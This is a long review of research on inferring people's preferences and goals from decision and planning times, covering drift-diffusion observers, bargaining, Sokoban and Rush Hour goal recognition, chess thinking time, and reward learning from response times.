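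The failed checks are more troubling. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone in Experiment 3 who got more than two of the eight checks wrong, but they kept everyone because the rule would have removed 212 of the 481 participants. Applying the exclusions gave similar results. The same rule would have removed 341 of 480 participants in Experiment 4A and 101 of 481 in Experiment 4B.

In the videos, the supposedly careless person looked focused, and some participants commented on the mismatch. The text messages showed no faces, but in them Alice called the cautious person "careful" and the careless one only "distracted". Gates and colleagues also suggest that a pause of about 9 seconds may have seemed too long for someone careless. If so, participants were using the pause to judge both how careful the person was and what the person preferred. This is sensible, and a fuller model would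 do it too, but the model Gates and colleagues tested treats the person's caution as known.

### How accurate are people's inferences?

The videos had no right answer, so they could not be used to check whether viewers' judgments were correct. The pauses were scripted, and viewers never learned what the bowls contained. To measure accuracy, researchers need decision-makers whose preferences they know from other evidence.

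Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, used real choices about sharing money. They first asked 16 people, whom they called dictators, to choose between two ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. Each dictator made 165 choices, which covered every pairing of 11 divisions, from keeping nothing to keeping everything. From these, the researchers estimated each dictator's ideal share, $P$. The value of a division in which the dictator keeps a share $x$ is

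$$s(x) = 1 - (x - P)^2$$

Suppose a dictator can keep either 80% or 40%. The difference in value is $0.8(P - 0.6)$, where $P$ is the dictator's ideal share, so the choice is hardest for someone whose ideal is 60%. A slow choice therefore suggests an ideal near 60%, even if we don't see which option the dictator picked. As with Anne and Bob, the speed of a quick choice alone doesn't show whether the ideal is above or below 60%, so an observer needs other questions with different midpoints.

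Another 46 people then observed the dictators. For each dictator, they saw 12 pairs of divisions and, depending on the condition, the dictator's choices, response times, both or neither. They estimated the dictator's ideal share after every four pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between their final estimates and the dictators' ideal shares.

| What observers saw besides the options | Correlation with the ideal share |
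|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 |
| Response times | 0.41 |
| Choices | 0.84 |
| Choices and response times | 0.84 |

The first correlation could be due to chance, but the others could not. Observers therefore learned something from speed alone. If we used these estimates to judge which of two dictators was more selfish, we would be right roughly 64% of the time using estimates from response times and roughly 82% of the time using estimates from choices.

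The researchers made the task easier than it would be in ordinary life. They showed observers each dictator's six fastest informative choices and six slow choices whose midpoints were closest to the dictator's ideal share. They left out choices that contradicted the dictator's estimated preference and ordered the rest to help observers learn. Observers would probably do worse than 0.41 with an ordinary run of 12 choices, in which many response times are intermediate.

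Adding response times to choices didn't help at all. Nor did seeing the times make observers reliably better at predicting what the dictators would choose in four new questions. Timing did help in the second experiment by Gates and colleagues, where the choices left B and C tied and only timing could separate them. Twelve choices between different divisions already show quite precisely where a dictator's preferences switch from one option to the other, so timing can add less. Bavard and colleagues also allow that noise in the dictators' choices or the observers' judgement may have limited accuracy.

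Observers learned enough to recognise which decisions a dictator would find difficult. They took longer to predict choices that the dictator had made slowly, even when the dictator's preferences were unlike their own, provided that they had seen some of the dictator's choices or response times.

### Falling short of the ideal observer

Bavard and colleagues compared their participants with a Bayesian observer that, like Gates and colleagues' observer, used the drift-diffusion model. Participants who saw choices did almost as well as this observer, but those who saw only response times did clearly worse, so they left some information unused.

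A simpler model matched them better. It keeps a running estimate of the ideal share and sorts each decision into slow or fast by comparing it with that dictator's average time so far. After every decision, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(O - P_{\text{old}})$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $O$ is the target. After a slow decision, the target is the midpoint between the two options. After a fast decision whose outcome is hidden, the model assumes that the dictator took whichever option is closer to the current estimate. The target is then 1 if that is the more selfish option and 0 if it is the more generous one.

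Suppose the current estimate is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.2. A slow decision between keeping 80% and keeping 60% moves the estimate towards their midpoint, 70%, and raises it to 54%. The dictator then makes a fast decision between keeping 80% and keeping 40%. Since 54% is closer to 40%, the model treats the decision as a choice of the generous option and lowers the estimate to 43%. If the estimate had been 61%, the same fast decision would have raised it to 69%.

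A fast decision therefore tends to reinforce what the observer already believes. If people reason like this, two observers who begin with different impressions of someone could watch the same fast decisions and end up further apart, each more confident than before. Slow decisions don't cause this problem, because the midpoint is the same whatever the observer believes. The ideal observer avoids the problem by keeping both possibilities open until other questions rule one out. That requires tracking five uncertain quantities at once, which Bavard and colleagues think is too much for people.

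People also have to judge how long a decision took. In the experiment, they watched each decision unfold without a clock, and anyone who mistook a slow decision for a fast one would have updated their beliefs about the decision-maker's preferences incorrectly.

### Hesitation when there is a right answer

Other people's pauses can also reveal what they know. Frydman and Krajbich (2022) studied this in *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, where people in groups of eight took turns guessing which of two equally likely states was true. Each person had a private clue and could see the earlier guesses, but not the clues behind them. If the first two guesses match, the third person may do best to copy them regardless of their own clue, and so may everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can lead the whole group to the wrong answer if the first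 two clues were misleading.

A guess that matches the majority looks the same whether or not the person's own clue supported it, but people made such guesses faster when their clue agreed with the majority. They were slowest when the earlier guesses outnumbered their own clue by two, which was also when they were equally likely to follow the clue or the group.

When participants could see these times, those whose clue conflicted with the earlier guesses were more likely to trust the clue if the person before them had been slow. This did not significantly increase earnings overall. Groups that had started off wrong earned modestly more, but few groups start off wrong.

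An example with invented numbers shows why the gain was small. Suppose each clue is right two times in three, and the first three people all guess A. The first two people's guesses reflect their clues and make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A. The third person would have guessed A whatever their own clue was, so that guess adds nothing. Your own clue points to B, which brings the odds down to 2 to 1.

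Now you learn that the third person hesitated, and you believe a long pause is twice as likely when someone's clue conflicts with the group. The odds fall to 1.6 to 1, so A is still the better guess. Even if the pause proved that the third person's clue pointed to B, the odds would only be even. The participants gave more weight to their own clues than this calculation does, so a pause could change their guesses more easily.

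Speed can also mislead. Krajbich told Medical Xpress (2021) that researchers still need to find out when a fast decision signals confidence and when it signals thoughtlessness. This matters in practice because faster decisions often have more social influence than slower ones, even though they may contain more errors, as Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) note in *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*.

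### Do people hide their hesitation?

So far, decision makers have had no reason to hide their preferences. In the cascade experiment, nobody's earnings depended on what others did, and response times were very similar whether or not others could see them. In bargaining, buyers do have a reason, because hesitating before rejecting a price reveals that the price was tempting.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, studied a two-round game in which a seller names a price for an item and only the buyer knows how much they value it. If the buyer rejects the price, the seller makes one more offer, but any profit from the second round shrinks by a fifth. If the buyer's value can be anything from 0 to 100, then under standard theory the seller should ask for 45 and then 37.5. A buyer who values the item at 75 is indifferent between accepting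 the first price and waiting for the second, since accepting gives a profit of 30 and waiting gives 80% of 37.5, which is also 30.

From the rejection alone, the seller can infer only that the item is probably worth less than 75 to this buyer. The response time narrows this down. Someone who values the item at 70 hesitates before rejecting the first price, while someone who values it at 30 rejects it at once. The seller should therefore lower the price less after a slow rejection than after a quick one.

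Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) tested this with 66 people in *Bargaining, Fast and Slow*. In the first part, sellers couldn't see how long buyers took to respond. In the second, sellers could see the response times of buyers from the first part while making them offers. Buyers had been slower to reject good prices than bad ones, and sellers took advantage of this by making smaller reductions after slow rejections. Buyers had no chance to disguise their timing because they had decided before anyone could see it.

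In another experiment, people first bargained without seeing each other's timing, then learned that the seller would watch the buyer decide in real time. Buyers then rejected offers faster, which hid some of their hesitation, but their response times still reflected how good the offer was.

One reason may be that lowering the threshold to decide faster leads to more mistakes. A buyer with a preference strength of 1 who halves their threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts their average decision time from 0.76 to 0.23, but their chance of making the wrong choice rises from 12% to 27%. An observer who still assumes a threshold of 1 will infer a preference twice as strong as they should.

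Pretending to hesitate is much easier, because someone who wants to hide their enthusiasm can make up their mind and then wait. Konovalov and Krajbich mention an earlier study of imagined bargaining, in which people were more satisfied when the other side accepted their offer after a delay than when it accepted immediately. The University of Birmingham's press release about the bargaining experiments, *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*, gives the example of people who wait before getting in touch after a first date so as not to look desperate. A long pause is therefore weaker evidence of a close decision when the person has a reason to appear reluctant.

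People can also fake quickness to seem trustworthy. Gates and colleagues describe research in which observers judged people's moral character partly by how fast they decided, and people who expected to be judged cooperated without stopping to calculate. A fast, generous choice may therefore reflect concern for reputation as well as a strong preference for generosity.

Many people don't think about timing unless something draws their attention to it. When participants in the bargaining experiments could see each other's timing from the start, there was little sign that sellers used it or buyers disguised it. They began to use it when the times appeared as numbers on the screen, or when the instructions pointed out that the seller could now watch. In an online survey by Konovalov and Krajbich, nearly half of the respondents said they pay attention to response times when they bargain.

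Real markets provide some evidence that people don't fully disguise their preferences even when money is at stake. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025) reports that both buyers and sellers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. An earlier analysis of millions of eBay negotiations, which Konovalov and Krajbich cite, found the same pattern among experienced sellers. Delays this long must include time spent asleep, at work or waiting for a better offer. They still carry information about how attractive the offer was, but an observer would need a different model to estimate it.

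## How does thinking time reveal goals in tasks with many steps?

In a task with many steps, a long pause often means that the person is pursuing a harder goal. This is nearly the opposite of what a pause means in a single choice, where hesitating suggests that the person doesn't want the chosen option much more than the alternative.

*Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes a move in a board game. Her move fits two goals, an easy one that earns little and a difficult one that earns a lot. She is probably after the easy goal if she moved at once, and the difficult one if she thought for a long time.

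With the film and the museum, she was deciding what she wanted. In the board game, she may already know that and be working out how to get it, which changes what the pause means. If she could have had the easy goal instead, the pause is even a sign of how much she wants the hard one, since she is willing to think longer to get it.

To use planning time as evidence, an observer needs a model of how much thinking each goal requires. The inverse planning described so far has no such model. Baker and colleagues assume that a person knows how far every square is from the goal and strays from the shortest route only by mistake.

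### Planners who don't think far ahead

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that planning takes no effort. In its model, a person searches for a route to the goal but stops after examining a limited number of positions. They then carry out the most promising partial plan they have found, and search again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

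The size of the search varies at random. After examining each position, the planner continues with probability $q$, and the search ends when the planner has failed to continue $r$ times. With the values the researchers used in most experiments, $q = 0.95$ and $r = 2$, a search covers 38 positions on average. The planner also chooses which positions to examine partly at random, favouring those that seem closer to the goal.

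Their method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, infers goals by running this model backwards. It starts with a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, it raises the weight of guesses whose plans match the person's moves and lowers the weight of the others. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of the part it has computed, so it never needs a complete plan for every possible goal.

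Sequential Inverse Plan Search can recognise goals that people fail to reach. In one of the test mazes, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent uses its only key on the nearer door without first collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck. Methods that assume people can always reach their goals would then rule out the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search correctly infers that the agent wanted it, because a planner with limited foresight could easily make this mistake.

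In another maze, the agent walks past a key, then turns back to fetch it, though it would need this key only for the blue gem. A Boltzmann-rational version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning kept giving the yellow gem a high probability because it treated turning back as a plausible mistake. People's inferences switched to the blue gem, as did those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search. Over ten such paths, the inferences of Sequential Inverse Plan Search correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann-rational method. This was a pilot study with only eight people.

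On mazes with three gems, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the true goal first in 74% of problems after seeing a quarter of a simulated agent's steps. The Boltzmann-rational method got 33%, no better than guessing, because the maze had too many possible states for its calculations to converge. A version of this method that received the agents' full paths in advance got 44% at the same point and later overtook Sequential Inverse Plan Search. With paths from five real people, Sequential Inverse Plan Search was right 79% of the time after three quarters of the steps.

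The method receives the sequence of states but not the time between them, although the model could readily use those times. An agent has to search when it needs a new plan but not while it follows an existing one, so pauses should occur where one plan ends and the next begins. The more positions the agent searches, the longer the pause should last. Without the times, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have to guess from the moves alone when the agent searches and how many positions it considers.

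### A planner that decides when to stop thinking

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky add planning time to the data. Most of their examples come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In one example, the worker has walked up to a box, and the walk fits two goals equally well. Goal A requires one push to the left, while goal B requires pushing the box away and then bringing it back. If the worker stops to think beside the box, goal B is more likely, because goal A needs no thought.

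To predict how long such pauses should be, the researchers built a planner that decides for itself when it has thought enough. In Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, they call it the Adaptive Lookahead Planner. It works as follows:

1. It starts from the current position and builds a tree of possible future positions.
2. At each search step, it follows the most promising branch to its end, adds the positions that could come next and estimates how far each one is from the goal.
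3. It uses these estimates to update the value of every earlier position on the branch.
4. It then either stops and moves, or takes another search step. It always stops if it has found the goal.

After $n$ search steps, the probability of stopping is

$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{n}{n + \gamma I e^{-n/I}}, \qquad I = \frac{v_1}{(1+\beta)v_2 - v_1}$$

where $v_1$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the planner makes the best available move, and $v_2$ is the cost if it makes the second-best move. The quantity $I$, which the researchers call the importance of the position, is large when the two moves seem about equally good. They set $\gamma$ to 10,000 and $\beta$ to 0.2 by hand, so that the planner's pauses looked human in simple navigation tasks.

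Suppose the best move leaves a journey of 10 steps. If the second-best move also leaves 10, then $I = 5$ and the planner typically thinks for nearly 30 search steps. If the second-best move leaves 14, then $I = 1.47$ and it typically stops after about 10. (This assumes that the estimates don't change during the search and that the planner doesn't find the goal first.)

In the planner, therefore, as in the drift-diffusion model, closely matched alternatives take longer to decide between. But here the alternatives are two moves towards the same goal, so someone who pauses because two routes look equally short may have no doubt about their goal.

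### From search steps to seconds

To infer the goal, the method asks how well each candidate $g$ explains both the moves and the times. If $a_j$ is the move the person makes in position $s_j$, and $t_j$ is the planning time before it, then

$$P(\text{moves, times} \mid g) = \prod_j P(a_j \mid s_j, g) \times \prod_j P(t_j \mid s_j, g)$$

The first product covers the person's moves and the second covers their planning times. This split assumes that, for a given position and goal, planning time doesn't depend on which move the person makes or how long they thought earlier.

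For the action part, the method calculates how much longer each move makes the journey to the goal, and the move's probability falls exponentially with this added length. For the timing part, it runs the planner to get an expected planning time $t^*$ and sets the probability of the observed time $t$ proportional to $\exp(-|t^* - t|)$. A goal is therefore less plausible when the observed time is further from the expected time.

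The planner's times are in search steps and a person's are in seconds, so for each goal the method scales the planner's times to make their total equal the person's total. For example, if someone spends 2, 3 and 7 seconds on three moves, the method scales the planner's times for each goal to add up to 12 seconds.

| | Search steps per move | Scaled to 12 seconds | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
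| Easy goal | 10, 10, 10 | 4 s, 4 s, 4 s | 6 s |
| Hard goal | 10, 10, 40 | 2 s, 2 s, 8 s | 2 s |

The hard goal fits better because it explains why the third move took so long. The method scales every goal to the same total, so only the pattern of pauses matters. A slow thinker therefore doesn't look like someone with a hard goal, but the method also can't detect that a goal is harder if it is harder by the same factor at every move. A goal that required 30, 30 and 30 search steps would produce the same predictions as the easy one.

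The method then has to combine the timing with the moves, but simply multiplying the two parts would make the answer depend on the unit of time. Suppose the moves make the journey to the easy goal 1 step longer than necessary and the journey to the hard goal 2 steps longer. If we measure time in seconds, multiplying favours the hard goal by about 20 to 1. In minutes, the timing mismatches shrink to almost zero, and multiplying favours the easy goal by about 2.5 to 1.

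Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding each goal's share of the total timing mismatch to its share of the total extra cost, then picking the goal with the lower score. The easy goal scores 1.08 (0.75 for timing plus 0.33 for extra cost), and the hard goal scores 0.92 (0.25 plus 0.67). The moves alone favor the easy goal, but adding the pause changes the inference to the hard one. However, shares don't reflect how strong the evidence is. Mismatches of 6 and 2 seconds count the same as mismatches of 0.6 and 0.2 seconds.

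In a more cautious version, the moves determine the ranking and timing only breaks ties.

### How much an accurate timing model helps

The researchers first tested the method on ten standard sets of goal-recognition problems, including Sokoban, deliveries and stacking blocks. These problems come with sequences of moves but no timing data. To simulate planning times, the researchers ran their own planner 100 times on each position with the true goal and used the average number of search steps. The method then ranked the possible goals using the first quarter of each sequence.

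They scored each method by dividing the average rank it gave the true goal by the rank guessing would give, then summing over the ten sets. Guessing therefore scores 10, and lower scores are better. The table compares two ways of judging the moves, one that estimates costs move by move and one that computes full plans. The accurate timing model is the planner, while the poor one skips the search and roughly estimates the length of the pause from the importance $I$.

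| How the method judges moves | Moves only | With accurate timing model | With poor timing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move by move | 6.06 | 3.76 | 7.48 |
| Full plans | 6.22 | 3.82 | 7.10 |
| Full plans, timing only breaks ties | 6.22 | 4.43 | 6.16 |

Using thinking time greatly improved goal inference when the timing model was accurate, but made it worse than ignoring time when the model was poor. On one of the block-stacking sets, the poor model worsened the average rank of the true goal from 4.43 to 10.08, close to the 11 expected from guessing. Using timing only to break ties gave up some of the benefit but removed the harm, so it is safer for anyone who doubts their timing model.

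Even the accurate model worsened results in one of the ten sets, Intrusion Detection, where the goals are attacks on computer servers. The average rank of the true goal fell from 1.99 to 3.16. The tie-breaking version again avoided this loss.

Timing helps most when there is little other evidence of the goal. In a separate comparison on the block-stacking problems, it improved the average rank by 0.86 places after a quarter of the moves, 0.33 after half and only 0.03 at the end, when the moves had already made the goal obvious.

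We shouldn't expect gains this large with people. Zhang and colleagues used the same planner to generate the times and to interpret them, so the accurate model was accurate by construction, as they acknowledge. Averaging over 100 runs also removed nearly all the noise, whereas a person facing a puzzle for the first time gives us only one pause to measure. The experiment shows what planning time could contribute if we knew exactly how people plan.

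### Recovering the goals of real players

The next experiment measured the planning times of fifty people recruited online, who were each given 24 Sokoban puzzles with one box. The puzzles used six maps with four goal positions each, and players saw only one goal at a time. On each map, two goals were intuitive, meaning that the first push on the best route brings the box closer to the goal, and two were counter-intuitive. One goal in each pair was harder than the other, and some of the harder goals were impossible to reach.

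The walls forced the first move in every puzzle, so it was the same for all four goals and revealed nothing about which one a person had. The time before that move could still be informative, because people were already planning what to do afterwards. Scaling the times as before would have made every goal fit perfectly, because there was only one move. The researchers instead matched times by rank, so the median human time over the 24 puzzles corresponded to the planner's median, for example.

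From a single pause before an uninformative move, the method gave the true goal an average rank of 1.75 out of 4, clearly better than the 2.5 for guessing. It did this with a planner that was not designed around these players. On each map, the order of the four goals by planning time was also nearly the same for the planner as for people, with no goal more than one place off.

The result is weaker evidence about one person's pause, because the statistical test has one case per puzzle and each time seems to be a summary over the players. The researchers note that individuals planned very differently, with some apparently working out the whole route and others only the next few steps. The researchers also chose four goals that differed in difficulty. If all four had been equally hard, planning time would not have helped identify which one a player was pursuing.

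The players didn't choose their goals, either, so the experiment can't show how much they valued them. It does show that planning time can help identify what someone is trying to do. To measure how much people value a goal, researchers would need to let them choose, like the friend in the board game, between an easy goal and a harder, more rewarding one.

### Do observers read pauses this way?

The same 50 people then watched a worker make three moves in a new set of puzzles and said which of two goals the worker was pursuing. The first two moves took 0.1 seconds each, and the third took either 0.5 or 3 seconds. People were less likely to choose the easy goal after the longer pause, although they still chose it more often than the hard one. The longer pause had a larger effect on the timing-based method, which usually switched to the hard goal. Apparently people thought a 3-second pause was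 more likely for someone with an easy goal than the planner predicted.

The 2024 study by Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky measured how much observers rely on timing compared with other evidence. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 95. Participants first tried to solve 23 Sokoban puzzles. Nine were impossible, and participants could press a button to say that a puzzle had no solution. Participants then judged which of two goals another player was pursuing, either before seeing any moves or after seeing three.

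The solving stage shows whether planning time differs between goals. On maps with an easy goal and a hard one, players planned the key move for an average of 2.84 seconds when they had the easy goal and 7.75 seconds when they had the hard one. On other maps, one goal had a single good route and the other had two competing routes. Choosing between two routes should cause hesitation, but players planned only slightly longer with two routes (6.83 seconds) than with one (5.94 seconds).

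The table shows observers' average confidence, from 0 to 1, that the player was pursuing the goal that needs less thought.

| Type of map | Before any moves | After a short pause | After a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy goal or hard goal | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| One route or two competing routes | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

On the first type of map, the long pause reduced confidence in the easy goal by 0.11 compared with the short pause. On the second type, the length of the pause made almost no difference, which seems reasonable because the players' own planning times had barely differed there.

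A single informative move changed observers' confidence about five times as much as a pause did. On a third type of map, where only one of the goals was possible, observers started with an average confidence of 0.56 in the possible goal. A move towards it raised this to 0.81, and a move towards the impossible one lowered it to 0.24.

Whether a goal was possible mattered mainly before people had seen any moves, when they favoured the possible goal 61% of the time. Much of this preference seems to reflect a broader assumption that people pursue easy goals. On the maps with an easy goal, it made no significant difference whether the other goal was very hard or impossible.

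The researchers turned this assumption into a simple prior. Each goal gets a difficulty score $s$, which is 5 plus the number of steps in the shortest solution. The number of steps can't count for more than 26, and an impossible goal counts as 26. The prior probability of goal A is then

$$P(A) = \frac{s_B}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A is 5 steps away and B is 15, the scores are 10 and 20, so A starts with a probability of two thirds. Across the 20 maps, these probabilities correlated with people's initial judgements at 0.91. An observer who starts with these probabilities needs fairly strong evidence to conclude that someone is pursuing a hard goal, which may be why a long pause rarely changed people's minds completely.

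### Which model matches the observers best?

To find out what kind of inference people were making, Zhang and colleagues compared 15 Bayesian models. Each combined one of three priors with one of five likelihoods. Some likelihoods came from simulations with the planner, and others from participants' own moves and planning times when solving the puzzles. One came from a traditional method that computes full plans in advance, and it did substantially worse than the rest.

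The best model overall used the difficulty prior and the planner's moves but not planning time. Adding planning time improved the match on maps with an easy and a hard goal but made it slightly worse elsewhere. The choice of likelihood mattered far more than the choice of prior.

Timing may still be worth recording, because the comparison measured how well the models predict what observers *believed*, not how well they identify what players were doing. Observers could have neglected useful evidence, just as the observers in Bavard and colleagues' study got less out of response times than they could have. The players' planning times suggest that the observers here did neglect it, since players took nearly three times as long over the hard goals as over the easy ones.

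The models may also have handled timing too crudely. They represented planning times as a bell curve around the average for each goal, but human times are usually much more skewed, with a few very long pauses. The models also always gave timing the same weight, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggest that people look at the moves first and turn to other evidence only if the moves are inconclusive. That would resemble the tie-breaking method from their earlier paper.

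### Thinking, remembering or daydreaming

A person who pauses may also be doing something other than planning. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) studied how people infer what someone is thinking during a pause when they already know that person's goal. They used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded car park so that a red car can reach the exit.

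Their model first estimates how much thinking a puzzle requires. It does this with a solver that begins with the red car and works backwards, asking which cars block it, which cars block those, and so on. The solver prefers to deal with whatever looks easiest to clear, because the researchers assume that people don't waste mental effort. The number of moves it considers, $n$, gives the pause

$$\text{pause} = \tau n + d$$

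where $\tau$ is the time it takes to think about one move and $d$ is any time spent daydreaming. The researchers estimated $\tau$ by asking five people to solve four puzzles in their heads. It averaged 1.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

Suppose a puzzle requires someone to consider 10 moves, which should take around 18 seconds. A pause of 15 seconds then needs no further explanation. A pause of 40 seconds would mean 4 seconds per move, more than three standard deviations above the average, so the person was probably daydreaming for part of it. A person who answers after 2 seconds probably remembers the solution.

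In the first experiment, 120 people watched videos in which a puzzle stayed still for 2.5 to 60 seconds before a character called Alex announced "Got it!" and solved it. They judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming. In the second experiment, another 120 people judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered. The table shows how closely three models matched the average judgement for each video.

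| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about the most promising moves | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Searches all moves in order | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Counts only the moves in Alex's solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

People therefore seem to judge a pause by how much thinking the puzzle requires. The number of visible moves is a poor measure of this, because two short solutions can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. But the experiments don't show that people's judgements are accurate, because Alex was fictional and the researchers chose the pauses. The researchers also told participants the possible explanations, whereas in everyday life we rarely know that a pause must be either thought or daydreaming.

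*Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning*, an earlier paper by the same first author, applied this approach to an agent's pauses in a maze. Berke and colleagues suggest that the approach could also explain how people infer which goal someone is thinking about, provided the goals need different amounts of thought. A later preprint, *People Reconstruct Others’ Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems*, partly addresses this in the first of its six experiments, which tests judgements about what another person is thinking about. The preprint also reports that people estimate how hard a problem is by thinking it through themselves, but that this doesn't bias their conclusions about others. For example, someone who finds a puzzle difficult doesn't simply assume that a quick solver cheated.

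In goal inference, a long pause may mean that the goal is hard or that the person thinks slowly. This work adds a third possible explanation, that the person is thinking about something unrelated to the task. The friend in the board game may be planning something ambitious, but she may also be thinking about dinner. A method that considers only goals has to attribute the pause to one of them in either case.

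### Do people think longer when it helps?

All these models assume that people spend more time on positions that need more thought. Chess is well suited to testing this because online games record the time of every move, and chess engines can estimate how much careful analysis helps in a given position.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million games. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to pick one move by looking one move ahead and another by looking 15 moves ahead. More thought was worthwhile if the deeper search found a much better move, but would have gained the player little if both searches led to equally good moves.

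Players spent more time on the positions where the deeper search helped. The relationship was stronger in better players, and also when Russek and colleagues considered only what a player could have known before thinking. This supports the basic assumption of the planning models outside the laboratory, with far more data than any of the puzzle experiments had. But the relationship holds on average, over very many moves. Russek and colleagues chose their measure to capture the effect of thinking in aggregate, and they don't claim that it is right for any particular position.

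The finding about better players matters for goal inference because, if beginners are worse at recognising when to think, their pauses will reveal less about the problem they face. A beginner may rush through a critical position without recognising it, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the player had nothing difficult in mind.

Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* reports an analysis of professional tournaments in which, among equally difficult positions, slower moves were worse on average, much as slow choices between foods tended to be less accurate. This is compatible with Russek and colleagues' results. Hard positions make everyone slower, but of two players facing equally hard positions, the slower one is probably having more trouble. A pause therefore reflects both the task and the person's difficulty with it.

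### Learning planning times from data

A model can learn planning times directly from recorded games, without a hand-designed planner. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) does this with a chess program called Allie. (This is Yiming Zhang, not the Chenyuan Zhang of the Sokoban studies.) Allie is a neural network with the same architecture as a language model, but it reads chess moves instead of words. The researchers trained it on 91 million fast online games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

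Allie uses the moves so far and the two players' ratings to predict the next human move, how many seconds the player will think before making it, and who will win. Its predicted thinking times correlate with real ones at 0.70, so they account for about half of the variation. This is a good result, because the data include pauses that have nothing to do with the game.

Allie also uses these predictions to set how much it searches. When the predicted human thinking time doubles, it runs twice as many simulated continuations before choosing its move. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, this helped it match its opponents' strength to within 49 rating points on average, across ratings from 1,000 to 2,600. Versions that didn't search, or that searched equally in every position, matched their opponents less well.

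Allie's predictions of thinking time could serve as a baseline for inferring goals, though Allie doesn't infer goals itself and there is little need to in ordinary chess, where both players want to win. If most players of a given strength would make a move in 4 seconds and one player took 20, an unusual plan might explain the extra 16 seconds. In the Sokoban studies, the expected times come from a planner that relies on assumptions about how people search. A network like Allie learns them from behaviour instead, but it needs a vast number of recorded games, and its predictions don't show why one position takes longer than another.

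Inferring goals would require separate predictions for each goal. Making those predictions requires recordings of people whose goals are known, which are easy to collect for puzzles but much harder for daily life.

### When planning happens before the pause

The recorded planning time for a move may not include much of the planning. Chess players think while their opponent is deciding, and may then reply instantly with a move they have spent a minute on.

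*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) may provide a laboratory example of people planning before their options appear. In this task, people make one choice that affects which options they will get next, then choose between those. On average, they made the first choice faster, even though it should take longer because it requires planning ahead. The study suggests one possible reason, which it doesn't test: people could plan the first choice during the 3.2 to 3.8 seconds between rounds, but had only 2 seconds before the second choice. Such early planning would be a problem for any method that starts timing when the options appear.

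People can also spread their planning unevenly over a series of moves. Someone might pause for 10 seconds to plan the next five moves, then make all five without pausing again. The Sokoban method assumes a fresh search before every move, so it would treat the speed of the last four as evidence that the rest of the route was easy. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting some of the earlier thinking towards each move. Another solution would be to add planning times to Sequential Inverse Plan Search, whose planner already works in bursts, though the combined method would have to infer where each burst began.

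Familiar tasks cause a different problem, because people may act from habit without searching. A commuter may change trains twice on the way to work without thinking, while a tourist studies the map to travel a single stop. If we judged difficulty by pauses alone, we would wrongly conclude that the tourist's journey was harder. Zhang and colleagues propose first identifying the moves that people seem to have planned, then using only those to infer the goal.

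Finally, a long pause could reflect a harder goal or slower thinking, much as a slow choice could reflect a weak preference or caution. An 8-second pause could mean 40 search steps by someone who takes 0.2 seconds per step, or 20 by someone who takes 0.4. The first person is probably working on a harder goal. We could separate the two explanations by first timing the person on a task whose goal we know. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) fixes the goal in this way and infers how individuals differ in effort. Berke and colleagues similarly showed participants two videos of Alex solving puzzles at normal speed before asking what the other pauses meant.

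## How much does response time speed up reward learning from comparisons?

In simulations, response times let algorithms learn a reward function from fewer comparisons, sometimes far fewer. There is much less evidence from measured response times, and one test on answers written by language models found no benefit. The reduction in comparisons depends mainly on how one-sided the choices are and how much of each response time reflects preference strength.

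For a single pair of options, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time gives the preference strength relative to the threshold. Learning a reward function is harder because it requires combining answers about many different pairs, often with only one answer per pair.

### Combining many pairs

Li and colleagues describe each option by a list of features and assume that its value is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm has to learn the weights, $\theta$. If $x$ is the difference between the features of two options, the preference strength is $x^\top\theta$, and the ratio becomes

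$$\frac{x^\top\theta}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The right-hand side comes from the data and the left-hand side is linear in the weights, so ordinary linear regression can find them:

$$\widehat{\theta/a} = \Big(\sum_x n_x\, x x^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_x n_x\, x\; \frac{\text{sum of choices for } x}{\text{sum of decision times for } x}$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of times the person answered question $x$. The result is the weights divided by the threshold, which rank the options in the same order as the weights do.

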